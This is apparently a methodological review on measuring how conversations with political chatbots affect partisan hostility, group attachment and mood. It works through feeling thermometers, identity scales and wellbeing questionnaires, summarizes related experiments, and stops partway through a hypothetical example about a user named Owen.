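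Grünewald, Buntfuß and Leininger argue in *Love, Loathing or Both* that feelings toward the in-group and the out-group are distinct concepts. Any study that reports the index should therefore also report both ratings, before and after the experiment, for the treatment and control groups. Researchers testing whether a chatbot makes people more hostile toward the other party should name the rating of that party as the main outcome before they collect data.

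Some people rate everybody high and others rate everybody low, and subtracting one rating from the other removes much of that habit's effect. This matters most when comparing different people, because an experiment that asks the same person twice already removes a good deal of it.

### More than two parties

In a country with several parties, researchers have to decide which ones count as the other side. The simplest method is to subtract the average rating of all the other parties from the rating of a person's own party. A common alternative measures how widely a person's ratings spread, and gives more weight to bigger parties. It needs no in-party, so it also works for people who don't feel close to any party. The calculation has two steps:

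mean = sum of (vote share × rating)

spread = √ sum of (vote share × (rating − mean)²)

The vote shares have to add up to 1, so researchers rescale them if the survey leaves some parties out.

In a hypothetical country, four parties won 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the vote. Jonas, who votes for the largest, rates them 8, 2, 6 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Party | Vote share | Rating | Share × rating | Distance from mean | Share × distance² |
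|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 8 | 3.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | −3 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 5.0 | | 9.0 |

His mean is 5.0 and his spread is the square root of 9.0, which is 3.0.

This index can mislead in the same way as the two-party one. Jonas's spread falls to about 2.6 whether he warms to party D by three points, from 0 to 3, or cools toward his own party by one point, from 8 to 7. Someone who rates all four parties at 0 has a spread of 0, as does someone who rates them all at 10. So a study in a multiparty country should also report the ratings for each party.

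A spread isn't comparable with a two-party gap either. With two parties of equal size, the spread is half the gap, so the first ratings in the American example give a spread of 32.5 and a gap of 65.

Rating every party can be tedious when there are many, as in the Dutch parliament, which had 13 in early 2021. Kasper, Schumacher and Bakker (2025), in *Establishing the Construct and Predictive Validity of Brief Measures of Affective Polarization*, compared short and full versions of the spread in 39 countries and found that three to five parties can be enough if they differ in ideology and cover much of the electorate. In the Netherlands, the best set of four consisted of fairly large parties from across the spectrum, while the worst contained small parties that were close together. An AI study should also include any party the chatbot talks about, however small, because a short list that works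 well for a general survey might leave out the one party whose ratings the conversation changed.

### Politicians or voters

When people rate "the Democratic Party", they might be thinking of its leaders or its ordinary voters. Druckman and Levendusky tested this by asking people to rate the other party, its politicians or its voters. People felt warmer toward the other party's voters than toward the party or its politicians. People asked about a party seem to think mainly of its politicians, so the usual feeling thermometer probably overstates how much ordinary Americans dislike the other party's voters.

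The ANES instructions may add to the problem. According to Fiorina (2024), they introduce the thermometer as a way to rate "political leaders and other people who are in the news these days". Respondents who hear this are likely to think of leaders.

The distinction also appears outside the United States. Areal and Harteveld (2024), in *Vertical vs horizontal affective polarization*, used 14 samples from 10 countries in which people had rated both parties or leading politicians and their voters on similar scales. They subtracted the party or politician rating from the voter rating and called the difference a voter bonus. People consistently distinguished between the two, though how they did so depended on whether they were rating their own side or another. The size of the bonus also seemed to depend more on which party people were rating than on what kind of person was rating it. Researchers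 therefore can't estimate feelings about voters by adding a fixed number of degrees to party ratings.

Areal and Harteveld suggest two reasons why people might judge voters less harshly. People tend to judge individuals more kindly than abstract groups, and many think that democracy obliges them to tolerate fellow citizens who disagree, but not politicians, whose job includes being criticised.

Distinguishing politicians from voters matters for AI conversations because many of them are about politicians. Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth, accurately, that a Democratic senator took bribes. Her rating of Democratic politicians might fall from 15 to 5 while her rating of Democratic voters stays at 35. A single question about "Democrats" might not distinguish this from a chatbot making her despise her Democratic neighbours, because her rating could drop by the same amount in both cases.

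Asking about voters still leaves some ambiguity, because people have to imagine one. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, argue that vague questions exaggerate hostility because they encourage people to rely on inaccurate stereotypes of the other side. In an experiment, Ruth might picture a furious activist when she reads the word "Democrats" before talking to a chatbot. If the chatbot mentions that plenty of Democrats go to church and rarely talk about politics, she might picture one of them afterwards. Her rating would go up even though her feelings about both kinds of Democrat were the same as before.

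Some researchers would call it a real improvement if participants came to picture their opponents more accurately, and it may well be one. It would still help to know that this had happened, so researchers can ask participants at the end whom they had in mind. They can also make the imagined person less likely to change between the two ratings by asking a more specific question, such as one about "ordinary people who vote for the Democrats but seldom discuss politics".

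### How the survey can change the answer

*Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) examines whether the ANES, the main source of American data, exaggerates polarization. The average gap between respondents' ratings of the two parties grew from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020, and the share of partisans who gave the other party a 0 grew from 8 per cent in 2000 to 40 per cent in 2020. The article discloses that Iyengar is one of the survey's principal investigators, but the tests are good and one of them found a problem.

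Tyler and Iyengar first looked at who takes part in the ANES. It consists of two interviews of about an hour each, almost entirely about politics, which might put off everyone except committed partisans. It does have more strong partisans than the General Social Survey, a large American survey mostly about other things. But when they recalculated the ANES results with the General Social Survey's mix of strong and weak partisans, the rise in polarization between 1978 and 2020 shrank only from 30.9 to 29.3 degrees. They also had 1,164 people from the General Social Survey answer the ANES questions in 2020, and these people were about as polarized as ANES respondents with equally strong party ties.

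ANES respondents answer some seventy questions about parties, candidates and voting before they reach the party thermometers, which might heighten their partisanship. Tyler and Iyengar tested this in an experiment with 1,000 people in May 2022. Half answered about 40 political questions, and the other half answered questions about topics such as phones, food and leisure. Then everyone rated the parties. The gap between ratings of the two parties was 2.7 degrees smaller in the political group, with a standard error of 3.0, so there was no sign that political questions inflate it.

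This is reassuring for surveys that track changes of 20 or 30 degrees, but less so for AI experiments. With a standard error of 3.0, the result doesn't rule out an increase of about 3 degrees, and the effect of one conversation might be no larger. Everyone in the experiment also stated their party about seven minutes before the ratings, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of reminding people of their party versus not reminding them at all. Researchers can address both problems by giving the treatment and control groups identical questionnaires.

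Tyler and Iyengar did find a problem with comparing online surveys and face-to-face interviews. In the two years when the ANES used both, the gap was larger online, by 7.9 degrees in 2012 and 8.8 in 2016. The ANES dropped face-to-face interviews in 2020 because of the pandemic, so part of the long-term rise comes from the change of method. Tyler and Iyengar estimate that face-to-face interviews alone would still have shown a large rise between 1980 and 2020, of 18.9 degrees compared with 27.1 in the mixed data.

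Nobody knows which method is more accurate. People may exaggerate their hostility online, or hide it from an interviewer. Either way, if users of a chatbot appear 8 degrees more polarized than people in a face-to-face survey, the survey method may explain the whole difference. The method must also stay the same between the first rating and the last. An ordinary survey page is safer for both ratings, because people might be polite to a chatbot that asks for ratings at the end of a conversation, as they may be to an interviewer.

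### Difference, avoidance and moral conviction

Campos and Federico think a gap in warmth is too crude to describe partisan hostility, and their scale divides that hostility into three parts. Othering is the belief that the two parties' supporters are fundamentally different. Aversion means disliking and avoiding people from the other party. Moralization is the belief that one's own party identity rests on right and wrong.

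*A New Measure of Affective Polarization* started with 45 statements and used four surveys in 2022 and 2023 to reduce them to nine and test the result. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the nine statements, slightly shortened, as a Republican would see them, with average scores from the largest survey, which began with 2,004 people. The wording and scores come from the paper's online appendix.

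| Part | Statements | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Othering | Republicans are very different from Democrats. Democrats live in a different world from us. Democrats act in ways we could never understand. | 4.56 |
| Aversion | I would not want to be friends with a Democrat. If I found out a friend was a Democrat, I would want to stop spending time with them. There are people I like who are Democrats (reverse-scored). | 2.55 |
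| Moralization | My identity as a Republican is connected to my core moral beliefs. It reflects my beliefs about right and wrong. It is rooted in moral principles. | 5.08 |

The average partisan sees the other side as rather different and their own loyalty as a moral matter, but doesn't want to end friendships over politics. Aversion and moralization were only weakly correlated (0.24), so someone can get a fairly high total score without wanting to avoid anyone. Researchers should therefore report the three parts separately.

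A total score can hide differences between its components. In the surveys, people with more aversion tended to know less about politics, while people with more moralization tended to know more. Because these relationships ran in opposite directions, the total score was negatively related to knowledge in one survey and positively related in another.

The aversion items add the most information to a thermometer. In one survey of 1,346 people, aversion was unrelated to the gap in warmth once Campos and Federico accounted for the other two parts. This fits Druckman and Levendusky's finding about social distance. Aversion was also the part most consistently related to anti-democratic attitudes.

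Moralization is less useful for judging hostile AI content because its statements are about one's own party. A rival scale by Finkel and colleagues measures whether people think the other party's supporters are immoral, evil or lacking in integrity. Campos and Federico tested similar statements, but people answered them much as they answered the othering ones, so they sensibly left them out of a scale with three distinct parts. If a chatbot tells Ruth that liberals have no morals, only the rival scale measures whether she now agrees.

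There is also little reason yet to expect the scale to detect the effect of one conversation. When Campos and Federico repeated it over about six months, people's scores were fairly stable, with an agreement of 0.84 for the full scale, where 1 is perfect. Stability is good in a measure of lasting attitudes, but it doesn't show how much scores change when someone's feelings do. A null result after a twenty-minute chat could therefore mean that the chat had no effect or that the statements are too general to detect one. The scale is better suited to studies that follow people for weeks. Anyone who uses it should specify which scale they mean, because McMurtrie, Philipp and colleagues have built a different one that is also called the Affective Polarization Scale.

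### Cold dislike and heated dislike

A feeling thermometer also doesn't measure how stirred up people are. In *Beyond Valence*, Kasper, Bakker and colleagues (2025) measure the valence and arousal of feelings toward political parties separately, using surveys of about 1,000 people each in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the two European surveys, participants rated from 0 to 10 how negative or positive their feelings toward each party were (valence), and then how mild or intense those feelings were (arousal). The American survey asked for the same two ratings from 0 to 100.

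In the Dutch survey, people also said how much they liked each party, and these answers correlated at 0.90 with the negative-to-positive ratings. A high correlation was expected because the two questions are so similar, but it still supports the claim that thermometers measure valence.

People who liked a party generally reported more intense feelings the more they liked it, but among those who disliked a party, some reported very intense feelings and others very mild ones. Intense dislike was most common toward the Dutch PVV and Reform UK, both on the radical right, and the American Republicans. People who were more polarized in valence had only slightly more intense feelings on average, with correlations of 0.18 in the Netherlands, 0.29 in the United Kingdom and 0.26 in the United States.

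Ruth might rate Democrats 20 on a feeling thermometer both before and after a chat, but be indifferent the first time and furious the second. The thermometer would show no change. The difference could affect what she does next, since angry people are more likely to protest and sad people may withdraw from politics.

The intensity question also has limits. In the British survey, Kasper and colleagues also asked about anger, fear, disappointment and pride toward each party. Valence and arousal together explained 73 per cent of the variation in anger, mostly because of valence. Across the four emotions, adding arousal and its interaction with valence explained only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the variation. Anger, fear and disappointment also had similar combinations of valence and arousal, so the two ratings can't show which of these Ruth feels. Researchers who need to know whether a chatbot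 makes people angry or afraid have to ask about each emotion directly.

For studies that need a single number, Kasper and colleagues combine the two ratings in a formula like the one for vote shares:

mean = sum of (arousal × valence) ÷ sum of arousal

weighted spread = √ (sum of (arousal × (valence − mean)²) ÷ number of parties)

If every arousal rating doubles, the weighted spread rises by 41 per cent even though likes and dislikes stay the same. This may be acceptable in a survey that uses polarization as one variable among many. In an experiment, it would bring back the problem with Ruth and Dale, because a higher score could mean stronger dislike or the same dislike with higher arousal.

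### A minimum set for an AI study

The review in *Political Psychology* recommends matching the measure to the research question, so no single list of questions will suit every study. Nine questions would cover the main possibilities in an experiment on whether a political conversation with a chatbot affects Americans' feelings toward the two sides.

| Questions | When to ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
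| Thermometer for ordinary people who vote for the other party | Before, after and weeks later | This is the most direct measure of hostility toward fellow citizens. |
| Thermometer for ordinary people who vote for one's own party | Before, after and weeks later | It shows whether a smaller gap comes from liking one's own side less. |
| Thermometers for each party's politicians (two questions) | Before, after and weeks later | They separate anger at leaders from hostility toward voters. |
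| Intensity of feelings toward each party's voters (two questions) | Before, after and weeks later | They can reveal a change from cold to heated dislike when the thermometer doesn't move. |
| Campos and Federico's aversion statements (three questions) | Before and weeks later | They ask about keeping company with opponents, which warmth predicts poorly. |

The set leaves out trust and trait ratings because they mostly duplicate the thermometer. If the chatbot's message is about character, ratings of one or two matching traits are worth adding. If the message attacks a narrower group, such as people who defend public broadcasting, participants should rate that group as well. In a multiparty country, they should rate the voters and politicians of four or five parties.

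The aversion statements don't appear right after the chat because people are unlikely to reconsider their friendships in twenty minutes, and many would repeat their earlier answers. Most people already reject the statements, which also leaves little room for improvement.

A dictator game is the best addition if the budget allows. Participants who guess the study's purpose can raise a thermometer rating by ten degrees at no cost, but giving a stranger from the other party another two dollars costs them two dollars. Each participant should play with one partner from each party, in random order, and each partner's description should include a few other details so that party stands out less.

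## Measuring attachment to a group

Ruth could answer all nine questions without revealing whether she thinks of herself as a Republican. The thermometers measure how much she likes Republicans, but people can like a group without feeling that they belong to it. To find out whether a chatbot has made her more attached, researchers first have to decide what she might be getting attached to, and then ask her about belonging.

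### Who is bonding with whom

"In-group bonding" can refer to at least three bonds in research on AI. A chatbot might strengthen Ruth's tie to other Republicans. She might treat the chatbot itself as a fellow Republican. Or she might join a forum for people who use the same chatbot and become loyal to them. The table gives a suitable question for each bond.

| Bond | Question |
|---|---|
| User and a human group | How important is being a Republican to you? |
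| User and the AI, as a fellow member | How far do you think of this chatbot as one of your own side? |
| Users of an AI with one another | How strongly do you feel that you belong with the other people in this forum? |

A change in one bond doesn't imply a change in another. Ruth may decide that the chatbot is on her side without feeling any closer to the Republicans on her street.

There is some evidence that users bond around an AI. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum with over 27,000 members, where people discuss their relationships with AI companions. It grouped the posts by content into six main themes, one of which was community support and bonding. This shows that members support one another in public, but not how attached any of them is to the forum, and top-ranked posts may be friendlier than the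 rest. A survey could measure that attachment by putting the forum's name into an ordinary identity scale, but it would need separate questions about attachment to the companion.

### Liking a party and belonging to it

*What Is It Like To Be a Partisan?* (2023) points out that many people feel close to a party without identifying with it, and call it "they" rather than "we". Someone like this might rate Republicans at 85 on a feeling thermometer. Ruth's father, a Republican for fifty years, might rate them at 40 because he is disgusted with the party's leaders. But he says "we have lost our way", and he takes it personally when others criticise the party.

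In *Political Partisanship as a Social Identity*, Huddy and Bankert (2017) compare partisans to sports fans. Weak fans go to games when the team is winning, while strong fans go even when it is sure to lose.

So a chatbot could change how much Ruth likes the Republican Party without changing how Republican she feels, or the reverse. Telling her that Republican mayors have repaired a lot of bridges may only make her like the party more, while repeatedly telling her that "people like us" get ignored may only make her feel more Republican.

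*Expressive Partisanship* (Huddy, Mason and Aarøe, 2015) found that a scale of partisan identity explained campaign activity better than strong opinions on issues people cared about. The study didn't compare identity with thermometer ratings, so it doesn't show that identity predicts activity better than warmth does. It also found that a threat to the party's status made partisans angrier than a threatened defeat on a central policy. A chatbot that tells Ruth her party is being humiliated may therefore make her angrier than one that tells her a border bill will fail.

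### Questions about identity

American survey researchers usually ask people whether they think of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, and then whether they are a strong or a not so strong partisan. These questions are too crude for an experiment, because a person could become much more attached to a party without moving from "not so strong" to "strong".

The scale by Huddy and colleagues has four questions. Researchers convert each answer to a number from 0 to 1 and take the average. Ruth's answers might look like this:

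| Question | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|
| How important is being a Republican to you? | Very important (0.67) | Very important (0.67) |
| How well does the term "Republican" describe you? | Very well (0.67) | Very well (0.67) |
| When talking about Republicans, how often do you say "we" instead of "they"? | Some of the time (0.50) | Most of the time (0.75) |
| To what extent do you think of yourself as a Republican? | Somewhat (0.67) | A great deal (1.00) |
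| Average | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Using only one of these questions would be risky. In Verasight's *Three-quarters say their party identity is important to them*, a survey of 666 American partisans in May 2023, 28 per cent said that being a member of their party was extremely important to them. That was the highest of the four answers, so the question can't record an increase in these people's attachment.

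Bankert, Huddy and a colleague developed a longer scale of eight statements for European countries. The table shows how many of 5,954 British respondents agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

| Statement (slightly shortened) | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| I have a lot in common with other supporters of this party. | 77 |
| I am interested in what other people think about this party. | 73 |
| When I meet someone who supports this party, I feel connected with them. | 57 |
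| When people praise this party, it makes me feel good. | 53 |
| When people criticise this party, it feels like a personal insult. | 27 |
| When I speak about this party, I usually say "we" instead of "they". | 25 |
| When I speak about this party, I refer to them as "my party". | 20 |
| If this party does badly in opinion polls, my day is ruined. | 14 |

The wide range is useful because the statements near the top can separate weak partisans from moderate ones, and those near the bottom can separate moderate partisans from strong ones. In the Netherlands, only 7 per cent said "we" always or often. But the Dutch survey offered answers from "always" to "never" instead of degrees of agreement, so the two countries' percentages aren't directly comparable.

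None of the eight statements is reversed, so people who tend to agree with everything will get high scores. Huddy and Bankert defend this by arguing that the statements measure how strong an attachment is, after people have already said which party they prefer. They add that reversed statements can confuse respondents, especially in translation. In a randomised experiment, the tendency to agree mostly cancels out between the groups, but it could still bias the results if one chatbot leaves people more inclined to agree than the other does. The four-question scale is safer here because its answers are not degrees of agreement.

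Both scales produce a single score. Leach and colleagues published a scale in 2008 that divides identification with any group into five parts. It has 14 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7, and researchers average each part separately. For Ruth, typical statements would be:

- **Solidarity:** I feel a bond with Republicans.
- **Satisfaction:** I am glad to be a Republican.
- **Centrality:** Being a Republican is an important part of how I see myself.
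- **Self-stereotyping:** I am similar to the average Republican.
- **Homogeneity:** Republicans have a lot in common with each other.

Satisfaction is probably the closest of the five components to warmth, and a chatbot that flatters Republicans might raise only their satisfaction. Solidarity is the best match for in-group bonding. Fourteen statements are a lot to answer three times, so a study of bonding could use only the solidarity and centrality statements.

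### Circles, fusion and money

The overlapping-circles measure uses pictures instead of statements. People see seven pairs of circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping, with one circle in each pair labelled "me" and the other "Republicans". They pick the pair that best shows their relationship with the group, and the number of that pair, from 1 to 7, is their score. This takes a few seconds. Researchers can also relabel the second circle "this chatbot" or "people in this forum" to measure all three bonds in the same way. The drawback is that nobody knows quite what a person means by picking the fifth pair instead of the fourth.

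Identity fusion is a more extreme bond, a feeling of being one with the group. Psychologists have used it mainly to study people who say they would fight or die for their group. In the picture version of the measure, people choose from five pairs of circles, and they count as fused only if they choose the pair with the "me" circle entirely inside the group's circle. In the verbal version, people rate seven statements from 0 to 6, such as "I am one with my group" and "I make my group strong".

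Fusion is a poor measure for a study of a twenty-minute chat about taxes. The picture version records a change only when someone starts or stops choosing the last picture, and few people are likely to do that in one sitting. Fusion makes more sense for a study that follows users of an extremist chatbot for months.

Allocation tasks from minimal group experiments measure favouritism instead of asking about it. In this simplified version, Ruth divides money between two strangers, a Republican and a Democrat, by choosing one of seven columns:

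| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person gets ($) | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Second person gets ($) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |

She chooses twice, with the Republican as the first person in one round and the second person in the other. If she wants to be fair, she picks column 4 both times. If she wants to maximize either the total given away or the Republican's share, she picks column 7 both times. But if she wants the Republican to come out ahead, she picks column 1 when the Republican is first and column 7 when the Republican is second. Picking column 1 costs the Republican $12 but secures a $6 lead. Her score is the number of columns her choice moves between rounds, which in this last case is six.

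That score measures Ruth's wish to beat the other group, which is different from bonding with her own. To measure goodwill toward her own side, researchers can add a round where she shares part of her bonus with a Republican stranger and no Democrat is involved.

Researchers can also run the task with groups they have just invented. They might assign people at random to a green or a blue team and have a chatbot tell the green team what "we greens" are like. These teams have no policies, so favouritism can't come from assumptions about the other team's opinions, as Orr and Huber argue it can in experiments with party labels. But people's feelings about a team they joined an hour ago are probably much easier to influence than their feelings about a party they have supported since their teens.

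### Two experiments that come close

I'd expect an AI that seems to share a person's identity to be more persuasive, and two experiments bear on this.

 Both measured persuasion, though, and neither asked participants afterwards how attached they felt to their party.

In late 2023, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 write short messages about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations (*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, 2025). In some versions, the model played a partisan Democrat or Republican. The 4,955 participants, split almost evenly between the parties, read messages for or against each position, then rated their support for it.

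Overall, messages from a role that matched the reader's party were not significantly more persuasive than messages from the opposite role. The difference was 1.7 points out of 100 when the messages argued for a position (p = 0.11) and 0.6 points when they argued against one (p = 0.60). Matching helped in two of the six cases, by 4.3 points when the messages argued that US elections are rigged and by 3.7 points when they argued against vaccine mandates.

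This is weak evidence about shared identity, because many participants didn't notice that they and the chatbot shared a party. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to reveal which party it was playing, and participants identified the party correctly only 46 per cent of the time. The experiment tested whether a party's style of argument persuades its supporters. A chatbot that openly says "we Republicans" might be more or less persuasive, and either kind of chatbot might change how Republican its readers feel.

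DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, made the chatbot look like an outsider instead. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to change the participant's mind in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, participants saw one of four screens:

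- no information
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party
- the same partisan warning, plus details of the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from the other party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28 per cent smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent). The general warning made almost no difference. Participants who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more.

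DiGiuseppe and Robison think the arguing fits a theory in which people defend their party against a hostile source. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who hear a source is slanted against their views have good reason to question what it tells them, even if they care little about their party. The warning's effect didn't differ significantly between strong and weak partisans, which is slight evidence against the identity explanation, although the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

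The survey included a statement about party identity being connected to moral beliefs, but participants rated it only before the conversation, as part of an index of affective polarization. The warning might have made them feel more loyal to their party, or only more suspicious of ChatGPT. Repeating an identity scale at the end would have helped to tell these two effects apart.

### Coding praise and attack in AI text

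Researchers who want to know why a chatbot changes people's attachment to a group also need a record of what it told them about each group. In an early method, described in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 language models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used another model to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher after "They are". In human text from the web, the corresponding figures were 68 and 69 per cent.

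When the researchers trained some of the models further on tweets by American partisans, the gaps grew to 361 and 550 per cent. One model then completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

However, pronouns are only a rough guide to groups. One model wrote "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience". The method counts this company apology as a negative sentence about an in-group. To code political text, the judge has to identify which group a sentence is about.

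*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) is a better example to follow. The researchers divided American news transcripts from 2013 to 2025 into segments of about 800 words. GPT-4o labelled a sample of the segments for eight features, including support for each party's viewpoints and negative sentiment toward them. A feature counted only if it was substantially present, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features in every prompt. They then trained smaller models on these labels to code all 3.5 million segments.

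The results for the three cable stations show why praise and attack need separate labels:

| Station | Supports own side's views (%) | Attacks other side's views (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 69.8 | 61.6 | +8.2 |
| MSNBC | 39.3 | 52.5 | −13.2 |
| CNN | 22.7 | 35.0 | −12.3 |

Dutta and colleagues use this difference to measure whether a station leans toward praise or attack. Like the gap between two thermometer ratings, the difference doesn't show how large either number is, so both percentages belong in any report.

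The study also measured how often praise for one side appeared with attacks on the other. On Fox News, the odds that a segment attacked Democratic views were 12.6 times as high if it also supported Republican ones. The equivalent figure for MSNBC was 4.2. The same calculation could show whether a chatbot can praise a user's party without disparaging the other one.

Three trained assistants coded 250 segments by hand to check the labels. GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, but it was more likely to miss attacks on Republican views and support for Democratic ones. It found 61 per cent of the segments that the humans had marked as attacking Republican views, compared with 75 per cent of those attacking Democratic views. It found 62 per cent of the segments supporting Democratic views, compared with 79 per cent of those supporting Republican views. These errors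 may make MSNBC and CNN look milder than they are. The main findings held up with four other language models, but those models could make the same errors.

A study of chatbots could use the method with a few changes. The television labels concern viewpoints, and criticism of a policy is different from contempt for the people who support it. The judge should therefore code each reply for several features separately:

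| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise for people in the in-group | "Republicans look after their neighbours." |
| Attack on people in the out-group | "Democrats look down on people like you." |
| Criticism of a policy | "The Democrats' border bill would cost too much." |
| Claim of shared identity | "We Republicans know what hard work is." |

Unlike DeepMind's "othering" cue, these labels don't require the judge to decide whether an attack is fair. Researchers can check the judge for political bias by swapping the party names in a sample of replies and running it again. The judge isn't ready to use if it marks an insult to Democrats as an attack but not the same insult to Republicans.

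### A test of the word "we"

An experiment could show whether a chatbot that claims to belong to a user's group strengthens the user's attachment to that group. Republicans and Democrats would discuss the same political topic with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. Both chatbots would support the participant's party. With Republicans, for example, one would say "we want a border that works", and the other would say "Republicans want a border that works".

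To keep everything else the same, a model could write every reply without "we", and a second step could reword the replies to include "we" for half the participants. The conversations will still diverge as people respond differently, so researchers should code the transcripts and check that both chatbots praised and attacked the parties about equally often.

Participants would answer the four identity questions about a week before the chat, in a survey that also covers other subjects, then again straight after it and a month later. The main result is the difference between the two groups' identity scores, taking their earlier scores into account. A few extra measures would help to interpret it:

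| Result in the "we" group, compared with the other group | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Higher identity scores after the chat and a month later | A stronger tie to the party |
| Higher identity scores after the chat only | A brief reminder of party loyalty |
| More overlap between the "me" and "this chatbot" circles, but the same identity scores | A tie to the chatbot, not the party |
| Lower warmth toward the other party's voters, but the same identity scores | More hostility without more attachment |

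One of the four identity questions asks how often people say "we" about their party. Someone who has just read "we" forty times may give a higher answer because the word is fresh in their mind, so researchers should also calculate the score without that question. In Ruth's earlier example, this would reduce the rise from 0.15 to 0.11.

The survey a month later should not mention the chatbot, and it should not fall just before an election if the first survey did not. Huddy and Bankert argue that the competitive side of partisanship fades between elections, so attachment could rise or fall depending on how close an election is. This would affect both groups, but it might also change how much effect the word "we" has.

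The scores could also fall. Participants would know they were talking to software, which can't vote or belong to a party, and some may find it ridiculous or manipulative for a chatbot to say "we Republicans". Asking them at the end whether the chatbot seemed like a real member of their side would help explain a fall.

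## Measuring mood and emotion

Ruth may feel tense after a chat and sleep badly even if her ratings of both parties don't change. To measure this kind of change in mood, researchers first have to decide how long they expect it to last.

### Minutes, days and weeks

| Time scale | Instrument | Typical question | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Two sliders, 0 to 100 | How unpleasant or pleasant do you feel right now? How calm or stirred up? | Just before and just after a session |
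| Days | Short phone prompts | The same two questions, plus whether the person has used the chatbot since the last prompt | Several times a day for a week or two |
| Weeks | Questionnaires on wellbeing, depression, anxiety and loneliness | How often have you felt cheerful in the last two weeks? | Before the study and at the end |

The first slider measures valence and the second measures arousal. Some researchers instead use rows of cartoon figures or an affect grid. An affect grid is a square on which people mark a single point to rate both. The format should stay the same throughout.

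Changes in arousal are harder to interpret than changes in valence, because either a rise or a fall can be an improvement. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an AI companion for 14 days and collected ratings on nine-point scales before and after 1,093 sessions. When people started out anxious, their arousal fell by 0.55 points on average. When they started out dejected, it rose by 0.78. The average over all sessions was a rise of 0.33, which describes neither group. Researchers should therefore report changes in arousal separately for people who start out anxious and people who start out dejected.

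Phone prompts let researchers record feelings as they occur, so people don't have to remember them. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* points out that people who look back on an experience give too much weight to its most intense moment and its end. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, had people report their mood often by picking an emoji. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) asked for ratings and voice recordings ten times a day for two weeks, or 140 prompts per person. Four or five prompts a day should be enough for most chatbot studies.

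For changes over weeks, the WHO-5 is a good general measure of wellbeing. People say how often each of five statements has been true over the last two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Researchers add up the answers and multiply by 4 to get a score from 0 to 100. These are the answers of Owen, an invented man who is about to try a companion chatbot:

| Statement (slightly shortened) | Owen's answer |
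|---|---|
| I have felt cheerful and in good spirits. | 3 |
| I have felt calm and relaxed. | 2 |
| I have felt active and vigorous. | 3 |
| I woke up feeling fresh and rested. | 2 |
| My daily life has been full of things that interest me. | 3 |
| Sum | 13 |
| Score (13 × 4) | 52 |

Moving one answer by one step changes the score by 4 points, so a small change in one person's score means little. Researchers often treat a 10-point change as the smallest that matters to an individual, and a score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression.

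People answering the PHQ-4 rate how often four problems have bothered them over the last two weeks: feeling nervous or on edge, being unable to stop worrying, having little interest or pleasure in things, and feeling down or hopeless. Answers run from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The first two make up an anxiety score and the last two a depression score, and a score of 3 or more on either suggests the person needs a fuller assessment. Most healthy people score close to 0, so the PHQ-4 can detect when they get worse but can barely detect improvement.

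The shortest version of the UCLA loneliness scale has three questions on how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), for a total of 3 to 9. An eight-question version, with a total of 8 to 32, suits experiments better because it can record smaller changes.

All these scales overlap. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used the WHO-5, the PHQ-4, the eight-question UCLA scale and a measure of social connectedness. They combined the 23 questions into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Having fewer results to test makes it less likely that an effect will appear by chance.

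The two-week window can also cause problems when a study repeats a questionnaire within two weeks. *Beyond Her* used the PHQ-8, a longer depression questionnaire, on days 0, 7 and 14. The standard PHQ-8 asks about the last two weeks, so half the period it covers on day 7 was before the study began.

### A lift every evening and a flat month

Suppose Owen chats with his companion at nine every evening for four weeks. In the fourth week his valence slider averages 42 before the chat and 56 after it, and it goes up every single evening. He also answered four phone prompts a day, both that week and in the week before he got the chatbot:

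| Average valence | Week before the chatbot | Fourth week with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 am | 55 | 55 |
| 2 pm | 53 | 52 |
| 6 pm | 45 | 43 |
| 10 pm | 51 | 54 |
| Whole day | 51 | 51 |

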